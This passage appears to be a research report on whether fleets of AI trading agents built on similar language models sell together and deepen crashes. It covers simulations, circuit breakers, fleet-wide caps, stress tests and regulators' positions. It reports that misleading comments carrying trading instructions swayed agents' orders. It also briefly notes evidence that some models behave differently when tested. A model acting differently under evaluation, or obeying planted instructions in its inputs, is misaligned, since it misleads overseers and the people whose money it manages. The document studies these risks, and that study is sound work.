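More capable models may also correlate more because their answers are steadier. Suppose two models have the same leanings, but random variation adds as much variance to each answer as the leanings do. Their single answers would have a correlation of 0.5, and their averages over five answers a correlation of 0.83. A more erratic pair with the same leanings would look less alike. The reason the correlation rises hardly matters for the market, since steady leanings add up and random variation cancels out. But averaging five answers overstates how similar two single orders would be.

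A remainder can reflect a sound response to useful information. If an analyst's view contains such information, two good models should both respond to it, and their remainders will be correlated. The correlation becomes dangerous when the models respond to something that is wrong.

### Sound information and misleading commentary

Ross and colleagues then let agents trade a single asset for 100 rounds. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 in round 33 and dropped to $90 in round 66. Each market contained agents that all ran on the same model, plus noise traders, who buy and sell at random. The agents saw recent prices, their own cash and shares, and an imprecise estimate of the true value. After each round, the price moved in proportion to net orders.

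The larger the AI agents' share of the market, the closer the price stayed to true value. When they made up the whole market, the models differed mainly in how strongly they responded to a gap:

| Model | λ | Remaining average error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Sonnet, the most capable of the three, traded the most cautiously and left the largest error.

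Noise traders are easy to beat because they know nothing about the asset. A two-line program that bought when the price was below the estimate and sold when it was above would have beaten them too. The runs show that the models can use a good estimate of value, but they don't show that the models use it better than a human analyst would.

In another set of runs, every agent received eight comments each round, all saying that the estimate was 25–30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. With only AI agents in the market, the average error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. With mixed, neutral comments, all of the agents' orders had pushed the price towards true value, but with the misleading comments, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so.

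The same similarity helps in one case and harms in the other because the agents' average estimate has three components:

average estimate = true value + shared error + average of individual errors

Adding agents shrinks the average of their individual errors but not the error they share, and it gives the group's estimate more weight in the price. Suppose an asset trades at $100 and its true value has just risen to $120. If the agents estimate its value at $120 and accept that estimate, they will buy, and the price will climb towards $120. If they instead believe the estimate is 27.5% higher than the asset's worth, they will value it at about $94 (120 ÷ 1.275) and sell, pushing the price towards a level $26 too low. In both cases, a larger group moves the price faster, with fewer traders on the other side to slow it down.

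In Kohli's simulation of wealth management, too, an error that reaches every agent does as much harm with ten model providers as with a few.

The commentary runs are an extreme case because the comments never stopped and no source contradicted them. The comments also contained an instruction as well as a claim, so some of the effect may come from agents following the instruction. There were only three runs per setting, compared with five without commentary. Each market used a single model, so the runs don't test whether mixing models from different companies would help. Three models are also too few to establish that more capable ones make a market worse.

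Some of the similarity came from the set-up. All agents began with the same cash and shares, so, as Ross and colleagues note, they reached their limits at about the same time, whichever model they used. Real customers' accounts differ much more. On the other hand, volatility rose with the proportion of AI agents even when the comments were neutral, although prices were closer to true value on average.

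### Four hundred agents in a falling market

Wang and Saxena first measured how three models trade, then simulated hundreds of agents with those trading habits. The models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, each made three decisions on each of 108 market snapshots. In every snapshot, the agent held 300 shares. The snapshots varied the stock, the price change over the past five minutes, whether there was a bad report about the company, and whether the shares were newly bought or worth 3% less than the agent had paid.

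Without a report, Luna never traded. Gemini often bought after a price fall if its shares were new, but sold in up to a third of cases if it was already losing money. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when it was losing money and the price had just dropped by 6%.

The price DeepSeek had paid for a share affected whether it sold, even though that price has no bearing on where the share will go next. The model behaved as if it had a loss limit, although nobody had given it one. In a fleet of such agents, those that bought at similar prices would sell at about the same point, much as if they followed a common rule.

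The simulated market runs for one hour and trades one share with a true value of $100. Value traders buy whenever the price is lower, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar of the gap. Steady selling therefore pushes the price down until they are buying as fast as others are selling:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

To imitate the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a program outside the fleet sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second. The formula gives a fall of $9.17, and the price fell 9.2% in the simulation.

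Wang and Saxena then added 400 agents holding a total of 120,000 shares. Each agent checks the market every 240 seconds, at staggered times, and sells its whole position in a single order. If all of them sell during one such cycle, they add 500 shares a second to the program's 733, and the formula gives a fall of 15.4%. When the agents behaved like DeepSeek, the simulated fall averaged 17.3%, probably larger because liquidity thinned. Price impact in this market can rise fivefold when volatility rises, and a single 300-share order then moves the price by 60 cents.

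The same arithmetic explains what happened when the agents checked the market more often:

| Decision interval | Fall from the formula | Simulated fall |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 15.4% | 17.3% |
| 120 seconds | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| 60 seconds | 34.2% | 35.9% |

Only the decision interval differs between the rows, and agents meant to hold for equally long in each. The crash became twice as deep because the same sales reached the value traders in a quarter of the time. When each agent had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, the fall was 13.3%. Simultaneous selling is therefore enough to explain the deeper crash, without any shortening of horizons.

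The price fell further when there were fewer patient buyers. With half the original number of value traders, the outside program alone lowered the price by 18.4%, and the agents increased the fall to 31.6%. With twice the original number, the figures were 4.6% and 8.6%. This fits the view that patient investors steady a market, though the simulated value traders are more dependable than real ones. They react every second and always value the share at $100, whereas many of the buyers in 2010 arrived late.

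The choice of model mattered too. Agents with Gemini's habits deepened the crash only to 10.8%, and those with Luna's had no effect. A mixture of all three models produced a fall of 12.8%, since a third of the agents behaved like Luna. Variety helped here because one of the models had a different habit, although Ross and colleagues doubt that using a variety of providers removes the correlation.

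False news had a stronger effect than falling prices. After one unconfirmed bad report, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold their whole position. In the simulated market, a false report led 400 agents to push the price down by about 9.6%, although the share was still worth $100. The agents owned 120,000 shares in total. A program that sold the same number evenly over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%.

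The models were more likely to trade on some false stories than others. Wang and Saxena also showed them false reports that had once moved real markets. For two of these, Luna nearly always held and usually answered that the news needed confirmation, while the other two models mostly sold. Gemini seemed to recognise one event from its training data, so tests based on famous episodes can make a model look more sceptical than it would be of a false report about a new event.

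Wang and Saxena cite a classification by Ng, who sorts AI-driven flash crashes into herding, error-cascade and disinformation crashes. The false report belongs with disinformation, as do the misleading comments in Ross and colleagues' market. The sales that deepened the outside crash are harder to classify, because the agents weren't copying one another and no false claim passed between them. They followed the same rule and saw the same price, which suggests that crashes caused by shared rules deserve their own category.

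### Limits that removed the agents' effect

Two limits outside the language model each reduced the fall from 17.3% to 9.2%, the same as without any agents. One freezes agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. The other stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. Both take effect without a response from the language model.

Both limits work by making agents hold. An ordinary stop-loss instead makes them sell, here at a 3% loss. With this rule, the price collapsed by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each group's sales pushed the next group past its limit. A loss limit can therefore lengthen or shorten an agent's effective horizon, depending on whether it halts the agent's trading or makes it sell.

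The 3% halt may have worked so well partly because 3% was the loss at which Wang and Saxena measured DeepSeek's selling. A model that started to sell heavily after a 1% loss would have finished selling before the halt took effect. The halt was less effective against false news because agents sold on the report before they had lost anything, and 6% of those runs still ended in a fall of at least 5%.

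Forcing agents to hold might trap their owners in a share whose true value has fallen. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the true value by 8%. Without the limits, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6–11.1% below the new value, and their owners did worse than they would have by holding. With both limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. The freeze can also interrupt trading needlessly in quiet markets, because the agents' own trades can set it off. In a calm hour, it interrupted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average, and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

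The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks helped less. With the pause in place, 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the outside crash to 12.9%.

### The theoretical case for faster crises

Jon Danielsson, who co-wrote the value-at-risk simulations, and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI will make financial crises faster and more severe, though leverage and the rush for cash will still cause them, as they have for centuries. Anand and colleagues describe the 2025 version of the argument as a global game, a model in which each investor has slightly different information and has to guess what the others will do. AI changes the game because it estimates the state of the economy more precisely, its users rely on common data, and it acts faster.

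The fund with 50 investors can illustrate the effect of precision. In theory, an investor with a private estimate of θ, the fund's strength, should leave if the estimate is below about 0.57. If estimates can be wrong by up to η in either direction, the share of active investors who leave is

share leaving = (0.57 − θ + η) ÷ 2η

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

| Actual θ | Rough estimates (η = 0.10) | Precise estimates (η = 0.01) |
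|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 35% leave | Nobody leaves |
| 0.55 | 60% leave | Everybody leaves |

A drop in θ from 0.60 to 0.55 takes the fund from complete calm to a full run when estimates are precise, but only makes a bad situation somewhat worse when they are rough. Precise estimates therefore make crises more abrupt but not necessarily more common, because the cutoff stays at 0.57. At a θ of 0.60, they prevent the loss of a third of the fund's active investors that occurs with rough estimates.

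Common data could remove the single cutoff. If every investor sees the same θ and knows that the others see it, the outcome could switch from calm to a run without any change in the fund. This could happen in the middle range of θ, where each investor's best choice depends on what the others do.

Anand and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this argument, but only partly supports it. When the language-model investors all saw the same middling θ, some stayed and others left. The Q-learning programs acted together, but kept to one threshold instead of flipping between outcomes. Both results depended on the presence of other investors, because a single language model or program investing alone switched from leaving to staying at a θ of about 0.50, as it should.

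Common information had a much stronger effect in the simulated markets, where the misleading comments and the bad report moved most agents in one direction. This is probably because the comments and the report suggested a particular trade, whereas an investor who sees a θ of 0.55 still has to guess what everyone else will do. If so, common data are most dangerous when they seem to make the right trade obvious.

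The argument about speed assumes that investors race to sell. If early sellers get better prices, each investor wants to sell slightly before the others, so the selling starts sooner. Wang and Saxena's faster agents did deepen the crash, but they were applying the same habits more often, not trying to sell first. In Anand and colleagues' fund, everyone who leaves gets the same amount, so no one has a reason to hurry. To test for a race, researchers could tell some agents that their rivals react within a second, and see whether they sell after a smaller price fall than agents that aren't told.

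Anand and colleagues also cite a study by Yang in which Q-learning programs could set off a currency attack. That study fits the theory better, but its game had only two players.

### Agents with a horizon

The agents in Ross and colleagues' markets had no investment horizon, meaning no date by which they needed the money and no planned holding period to cut short. The agents in Wang and Saxena's main runs had none either. Wang and Saxena showed the model one-minute prices and asked for a single order, so it could reasonably have treated the task as day trading.

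*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) is closer to the subject because its simulation varies how long the market lasts. Agents trade a single stock through an order book. In finite markets, they know the number of rounds, and each share pays out its fundamental value at the end. In infinite markets, they know of no end date, and their final wealth depends on the last market price.

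In one example, the share pays an expected dividend of $1.40 a round and the interest rate is 5%, so the share is worth 1.40 ÷ 0.05 = $28. An agent that pays $35 in a finite market can expect to lose $7 on the share itself if it holds to the end. In an infinite market, it may still profit if somebody later pays $40. Agents have a reason to care about value when the payout is known, but more reason to guess what others will pay when the market is open-ended. A later presentation by Lopez-Lira includes bubbles in infinite markets among its examples. However, the end date is part of the market's design, and the agents don't choose how long to hold and forecast the price only one round ahead.

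Lopez-Lira's agents also followed their instructions even when this lost them money. An agent told to be a value investor tended to buy whenever the price was below fundamental value, which would help support prices in a falling market. A momentum trader following its instructions just as closely would sell as prices fell. Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on similar models might still respond similarly to particular market conditions.

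Wang and Saxena's runs with investor personas come closest to testing a long horizon under stress. They told a fifth of the agents that their owner was a buy-and-hold saver, and the rest that their owner was a value investor, a momentum trader, a conservative retiree or a day trader. With these personas, DeepSeek agents sold after the bad report in 67% of cases instead of 100%, because those acting for the saver and the value investor held. In the outside crash, prices fell 14.1% instead of 17.3%.

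So an agent can keep to a stated horizon after bad news, at least for one decision. Hansen and Lee's personas, which had made little difference, described emotions and professional roles, whereas "buy and hold" is closer to an instruction about what to do. But Luna, which had never sold on falling prices alone, did so when it acted for a momentum trader. 400 Luna agents with the five personas also deepened the outside crash from 9.2% to 12.7%.

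How long agents stay out of the market after selling remains unknown. Wang and Saxena's snapshots covered only agents that already held 300 shares, so they didn't measure when an agent with no shares would buy again. The simulated agents also don't learn from a crash, and follow the same measured habits throughout. In contrast, the Q-learning programs in Anand and colleagues' fund became too quick to leave after a few bad losses. Real agents that carry memories between sessions could become quicker or slower to leave.

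Wang and Saxena's results are fairly stable within their own market. They ran most settings 50 times, and when they allowed for having only nine answers per market state, the 17.3% fall became a range of 15.8–18.1%. They also let Luna make each agent's decisions live after the false report, and the market crashed as often as it had with the measured habits. But their market is only about as deep as that of a thinly traded stock. Like Ross and colleagues' market, it has only one asset, so agents can't hedge with another share or move into bonds.

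### Comparisons with human traders

A simulation can show whether AI agents would make crashes worse than today's traders do only if it replaces people with agents and keeps everything else the same. Ross and colleagues replaced random traders instead of people. Wang and Saxena added agents and the agents' 120,000 shares to an existing market. If 400 people had owned those shares, some of them would have sold in the crash too.

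The stop-loss runs suggest that the effect of AI agents could depend heavily on which investors they replace. Brokers execute stop-losses automatically, so it makes little difference whether the owner is a person or an agent. Replacing 400 investors who all had stop-losses at 3% with 400 DeepSeek agents would have made the simulated crash much milder, while replacing 400 people who never look at their accounts would have made it worse. Real stop-losses are set at more varied levels, which would make a complete collapse less likely.

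*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with people in a classic laboratory market. Traders in this market know the asset's fundamental value, yet human participants often bid the price far above it before it crashes. According to a survey, *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), each single-model market had 20 copies of one model with the same prompt. The six models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

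In Henning and colleagues' simulated market, the models mostly kept the price near fundamental value and didn't reliably produce the large bubbles that people do. Their strategies, which Henning and colleagues call "textbook-rational", also varied less than people's. The near-identical agents were therefore steadier traders than a varied group of humans. But the agents knew what the asset was worth, which investors are least sure of in a panic.

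## Ways to keep AI agents from selling together

Spreading AI agents over more language models is the natural remedy if they sell together because they run on the same one. It won't help if they sell together because they share a rule for cutting risk, unless that rule changes too. Earlier simulations don't show whether using more models would be enough. Wang and Saxena's DeepSeek agents sold losing shares although nobody had given them a loss limit, and the crash was milder when other models held some of the shares. However, Ross and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to make the same errors.

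In October 2026, Kohli, an independent researcher, compared the two remedies in a simulated market where AI agents manage the savings of about 3,000 clients.

### A simulated wealth-management industry

The market has 20 large American stocks and moves in steps of one trading day. For the part of each stock's return that the agents don't cause, Kohli drew blocks of about 20 consecutive days from real prices between 1990 and 2022, which keeps turbulent stretches together. In the main runs the agents manage 5% of the market. Their trades move prices by

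price impact = daily volatility × √(unabsorbed orders ÷ daily volume)

If daily volatility is 2% and the agents' unabsorbed sales equal 4% of a day's volume, the price falls by 0.4% (2% × √0.04). Four times the sales would lower the price by 0.8%. About 5% of the unabsorbed orders disappear each day as liquidity returns.

Each agent keeps a set share of its client's money in stocks, between 30% and 90%, and holds more of the stocks it currently prefers. It updates its preferences only when the client gets in touch. The chance of that is 10% after a day with no market move, 25% after a typical move and 55% after a move three times as large.

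Risk overlays run every day, whether or not the client gets in touch. Half of the agents have a volatility target. An agent that normally keeps 60% in stocks aims for a portfolio volatility of no more than 12% a year, so if its estimate reaches 24%, it cuts its stock holding to 30%. Three in ten agents have a drawdown rule, which halves the stock holding once the portfolio is 15% below its peak and restores it when the loss has shrunk to 7.5%. All the agents estimate volatility the same way and trade on the day a rule is triggered.

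Kohli's simulation represents language models by how much their views agree, without running any. In the baseline, 40% of the variation in agents' views is personal to the client, and the rest comes from the model. Of the model's part, 48% is common to all providers, a figure Kohli took from Ross and colleagues. The providers' market shares match chatbot usage in September 2026, when the largest had 80.5%. With these numbers, the whole group's views are equivalent to those of about two independent traders. An unlimited number of providers with equal market shares would raise that only to 3.5.

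### Daily checks and monthly reviews

Kohli's main measure is the tail fall. The agents' own trades push the index down by more than this amount in only 1% of five-day periods. The tail fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Other runs at 5%, with different random draws, gave about 1.9%, so the levels are less reliable than comparisons between runs that share the same draws.

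One such comparison replaced the agents with a conventional automated adviser that uses the same views but reviews each client only once every 21 trading days. At a 5% market share, the agents' tail fall was 1.82 times the adviser's, with a margin of error of ±0.79, so the true ratio could be barely above 1. At other market shares, the estimates ranged from 1.47 to 1.90.

The shorter decision interval may not explain the whole result, because the agents and the conventional adviser differ in other ways too. The conventional adviser waits for larger gaps between actual and target holdings before it trades, and it ignores the client's attention. It also staggers its reviews, so only about one in 21 of its clients can sell on any one day, however alarming the news. The staggering may matter as much as the longer interval. A cleaner experiment would let the agents check every account daily but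 trade each one only on its own day of the month.

Neither kind of adviser has an investment horizon. The risk overlays can shorten the time a client holds her stocks, and the comparison shows how quickly that happens across the market.

### Varied rules and staged selling

Kohli then changed one feature of the agents at a time, keeping the stock returns and the clients the same:

| Change | Effect on the tail fall |
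|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | +0.2% |
| Much more personal views | +6% |
| Heavy random noise in each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Cap on the agents' share of trading | −35% |
| Varied overlay settings | −52% |
| Varied settings, five-day trades and the cap | −63% |
| All three, plus ten providers and somewhat more personal views | −62% |

More providers made no difference because agents mostly judge stocks relative to one another. An agent that rates Apple above Ford buys Apple and sells Ford, which leaves the index about where it was. To push down the whole market, agents have to reduce their holdings of every stock at once, which the overlays make them do in this simulation.

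The varied settings gave agents different volatility targets, look-back windows and drawdown thresholds. Once agents' orders pass 20% of a day's trading volume, the cap limits them to 10%. Used alone, the cap was in force on 14.6% of days, which interferes a lot with ordinary trading. Combined with the other two changes, it was needed on only 0.7% of days. Kohli found no measurable harm to clients' welfare from the combination, though the estimates are imprecise.

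The best remedy depends on the overlay. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings cut the tail fall by 65%, while staging trades cut it by only 19%. Most of the volatility comes from outside the agents' own trading, so selling more slowly doesn't remove the signal to sell. When every agent had a drawdown rule, staging trades cut the tail fall by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients with different proportions of their money in stocks already reach a 15% loss at different times. Varying the thresholds may also help less when volatility rises, because funds with different loss limits then exit at closer dates.

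Staged selling can still hurt a client when the price fall is justified. Suppose an agent has to sell 100 shares and the price drops from $100 by $2 a day on bad news that turns out to be true. Selling at once raises $10,000, while selling 20 shares a day for five days raises $9,600. The client gains from staged selling only if other agents would otherwise have pushed the price too low by also selling at once.

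Kohli also replayed real crises with agents managing 10% of the market, which would be trillions of dollars. Without the agents, these stocks fell about 40% in 2020. The agents deepened that fall by 8.6 percentage points, or by about 2.5 points with the three changes combined. In the slower 2008 crisis, the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom, and the final low was slightly higher than without them.

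### When the model is the rule

The result for model providers depends on how Kohli built the agents. The overlays are separate from the language model, so switching a client to another provider can't change the rule that makes the client's agent sell. The model's views can only tilt a portfolio modestly. Wang and Saxena's agents had no overlays in their main runs, so model habits like DeepSeek's took the place of the rule. For such agents, using several models does vary those habits.

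Someone who runs a fleet of agents can test whether the selling comes from their risk overlays or from the model by switching off the overlays and showing the agents a falling market. If they still sell, the model is at least part of the problem.

Having more providers also limits the damage from an error at one of them. When false pessimism reached only the clients of the largest provider, which had 80% of the market, the index fell by 1.05%. The same error at one of ten equally sized providers lowered it by 0.19%.

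Kohli's case for varied rules is persuasive, but it rests on one author's model, with 20 large stocks and no investors who buy shares because they are cheap. Selling also triggered little further selling in the model. Even in a harsher version, where every agent had an overlay and price impact grew in proportion to sales, a 1% fall led to further sales worth only about another 0.06%. The agents sold together mainly because they were all responding to the same outside turbulence. The feedback could be much stronger in a market with many leveraged holders, and a cap on trading might then help more relative to the other changes.

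### Trading halts

American stock exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash. Under the current rules, all stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless it is late in the afternoon. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The exchanges added limits for single stocks in response to the flash crash of 2010. For most of the day, a large company's shares can't trade more than 5% away from their average price over the past five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

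A fleet could do a lot of damage without triggering either. A share that loses 1% every five minutes can fall from $100 to $94 without reaching its limit, because the average falls too. Most of the tail falls in Kohli's simulations were between 1% and 3% over five days, far from 7% in one day. Kohli considers market-wide breakers necessary but says they "act late".

In 1991, the economists Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein set out the main argument for halting trading. When prices move fast, a buyer who sees a share at $94 doesn't know whether her order will go through at $94 or $99, so she may stay away. A halt gives her time to see how many shares are for sale and to name a price. The five-second pause in the E-mini in 2010 fits this argument. March 2020 fits it more loosely. The S&P 500 set off the 7% breaker on four days that month but never fell as far as 13%, though it came close on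 16 March, when it closed 12% down. Nobody knows what would have happened without the halts.

China's experience was much worse. On 4 January 2016 it introduced a breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell by 7%. The index hit both limits on the first day, falling the last two percentage points in about six minutes after the 15-minute halt. On 7 January the same fall took a minute or two, and the market closed for the day about half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

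Those six minutes look like a rush to sell. If volatility is 3% a day, the typical move over six minutes of China's four-hour trading day is about 0.5%, so a further fall of two points is more than four times the typical move. In a 1994 theoretical paper, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described how a trader who fears that the market is about to close will sell now, even if she would rather wait, and her sale brings the closure nearer. The circuit breaker itself then causes horizon compression, because someone who had planned to sell over the next month has only minutes to do it.

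A weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders were also pushing Chinese shares down that week. Prices rose on the day after the suspension, then fell much further by the end of the month. The breaker probably made two bad days worse but had less to do with the slump as a whole. Its thresholds were also unusually close together. The American ones are six percentage points apart, so sellers have less reason to think that trading is about to halt.

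AI agents could make a rush to sell before a trading halt more likely, since every agent can read the exchange's rules and calculate exactly how much further prices must fall to trigger the halt. Researchers could test this by showing agents the same 4% fall, telling half of them that trading stops at 5%, and seeing whether that half sells more.

### What a fleet does during a pause

A trading pause gives slow buyers time to arrive, but it also lets every agent in a fleet decide whether to sell before trading resumes. Wang and Saxena's 400 agents each check the market every four minutes, at staggered times. All of them would check it during a five-minute pause, so sales that would have been spread over four minutes would reach the reopening auction together. If buyers had placed bids for 150,000 shares near the last price before the auction, it could absorb the 120,000 shares the agents were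 selling. If they had bid for only 20,000, trading would reopen with a much larger price drop than the one that caused the pause.

Whether the agents would all decide to sell depends on what they know. In Anand and colleagues' experiment, copies of the same model split when the right choice was unclear, so a pause after an unexplained fall might produce a mixture of buyers and sellers. After a false report that seems to make selling the right choice, they would probably all decide to sell again five minutes later, unless the company had denied the report. A halt would therefore be most useful for fleets if it lasted until new information arrived. Five minutes is a short time for a company to find out what has happened, check it and publish a statement.

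Long halts cause problems of their own. An investor who faces a margin call and can't sell the halted share will sell something else, which spreads the fall. Halts can also remove prices that other traders rely on, as in sterling futures in 2016. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual securities nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds. The pauses made it hard for traders to value the funds or hedge them, and some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held.

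### Limits outside the model

Controls similar to the freeze and the loss halt in Wang and Saxena's simulation already exist for individual firms. American brokers have to check orders against preset limits before sending them to an exchange, and European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a way to cancel all their orders at once.

A fleet spread over many brokers could pass all these checks. If ten brokers each limit their customers' agents to 5% of the trading in a share, and the agents at each broker sell 4%, no broker sees a breach even though agents account for 40% of all trading in the share. A cap on the whole fleet requires someone to know its total trading across brokers.

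Brokers don't want to share their customers' trades, but Kohli shows that a supervisor needs only totals. If N agents each trade in standard units, and the typical size of their net order is S, the effective number of independent traders is N² ÷ S². For 10,000 agents with a typical net order of 3,162 shares, that is about 10. Each platform could add up its own clients' trades, and encryption could combine the platforms' totals without revealing any of them. The system would also add a little random noise to protect individual clients. In the simulation, a trading cap based on these totals worked as well as one based on exact figures when there were a million clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap needlessly on many days.

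Kohli also built a warning index from the agents' total orders, market volatility and price impact. Across simulated markets with randomly chosen features, the index explained 56% of the variation in later tail falls, while the concentration of model providers explained none. The test somewhat overstates the index's performance, because all those markets follow the price-impact formula from which Kohli derived it. The data needed to calculate the index would be useful even if the formula were wrong.

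### Stress tests on fleets

A stress test could show how a fleet of agents behaves before it trades with real money. The test needs more than one round because the first agents' sales change the prices that the others respond to. Suppose 300 of 1,000 agents sell after a 5% fall, another 300 sell after a 7% fall, and the rest hold. If the test shows every agent a 5% fall, 300 will sell in the first round. If their sales push the price down another two percentage points, 300 more will sell in the second, for a total of 600.

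Breeden argues that AI makes exercises of this kind more important, and describes the Bank of England's experience with them. In these exercises, financial firms respond over several rounds as they learn what the others have done. A test of trading agents could also record their planned holding periods.

Tests are a less reliable guide to how an AI agent will behave than to how a fixed program will. Breeden mentions evidence that some models behave differently when tested, and an update to the model could make an old result worthless. Firms would have to repeat the tests after each update, using invented events.

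### Telling agents to hold or to buy

The simplest way to keep agents from selling together may be to instruct them not to. Lopez-Lira's traders followed their instructions even when they lost money by doing so, and Wang and Saxena's buy-and-hold agents mostly did the same. Breeden raises the possibility of including public policy goals in agents' objectives. The difficulty is that someone has to own the shares while their price falls.

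In Anand and colleagues' fund, whether an instruction to hold loses money depends on the fund's strength, θ. When θ is 0.60, leaving early for a payment of 1 is the better choice only if more than 20 others leave. If ten of the 30 investors who can leave have agents under orders to stay, each of the other 20 can expect at most 19 others to leave. They should therefore stay too, and everybody gets 1.20. When θ is 0.45, the 20 free investors leave anyway, and the ten who stay get 0.75 each instead of 1. A hold instruction therefore protects investors from a panic but loses them money when the bad news is true, and an agent in the middle of a fall usually can't tell which it is facing.

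A saver can choose the risk of telling her agent never to sell before 2035, but a broker that quietly adds the same instruction to every customer's agent makes that choice for them. A firm with a duty to act in its clients' interests would struggle to justify this by its benefit to the market. A disclosed default that customers could switch off would be easier to defend, though the most nervous customers would presumably switch it off first.

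Agents with orders to buy as prices fall can also run out of money. If 1,000 agents each have $10,000 in cash and spend $1,000 for every 1% the price drops, together they buy $1 million worth per percentage point until the price is down 10%, when they all stop. Speculators who knew the rule could sell to them on the way down. Varying the amounts and trigger prices would make the stop more gradual, just as it spreads out the selling under rules that sell.

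The alternative is to use public money to buy what the agents are selling. In the autumn of 2022, when falling prices forced British pension funds with leveraged positions to sell gilts, the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of them. It had no margin calls to meet, so it could wait, and it later sold the gilts at a profit. Taxpayers bore the risk in the meantime. Owners of AI agents who expected a similar rescue would have less reason to prepare for a crash.

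### Where officials stand

Officials mostly regard agents selling together as a future danger. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (April 2026) reports its Financial Policy Committee's view that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, and adds that the risks are likely to grow, perhaps rapidly. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened, and said its tests would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs.

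Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, has warned about trading agents for longer than most. In a 2024 speech, reported in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep*, Hall worried that AI trading on estimates of value could make markets brittle and highly correlated, and that AI trading on order flow could learn to amplify shocks. In October 2025, Hall told members of parliament that there was no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, Hall was warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). These positions are compatible because the warnings concern what agents could do once they trade on a larger scale.

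In June 2026 Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Breeden also doubts that a person can realistically approve everything agents do. The Bank of England said in its November report that recent incidents show how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. According to Business Quarter's summary of the report, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee thinks that harm could arise even if every agent works as intended. The committee still regards the use of agents in systemically important functions as limited, and wants safeguards to increase as agents gain authority.

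The most relevant official research is Project Logos, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to learn what makes the agents' decisions more or less correlated. According to a one-page BIS summary, also titled *Project Logos*, they will also study amplification under stress and ways to change the agents' behaviour. The project was still under way at its June 2026 update and had published no results. Because its agents manage portfolios over time, the project could measure planned holding periods, though that isn't among its stated aims.

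The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, wants firms to build safeguards against AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). Its 12 recommended practices include management oversight, testing and incident handling. Britain's FCA is planning rules for agents that act for customers, and PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) lists identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution among the subjects. Good practice at each firm will catch faulty agents, but it does little to stop thousands of agents that work properly at different firms from selling on the same signal. Rules on identity could help indirectly, because a supervisor who can tell which orders come from agents can add them up.

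Two related US proposals from 2023 never took effect. Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced a bill that would have had the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of senior regulators, coordinate the response to AI threats to financial stability. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress. The SEC proposed rules on brokers and advisers that use predictive technology to steer customers, then withdrew them in June 2025. Those rules addressed conflicts of interest between a firm and its customers, and would not have stopped advisers without such conflicts from all running the same risk overlay.
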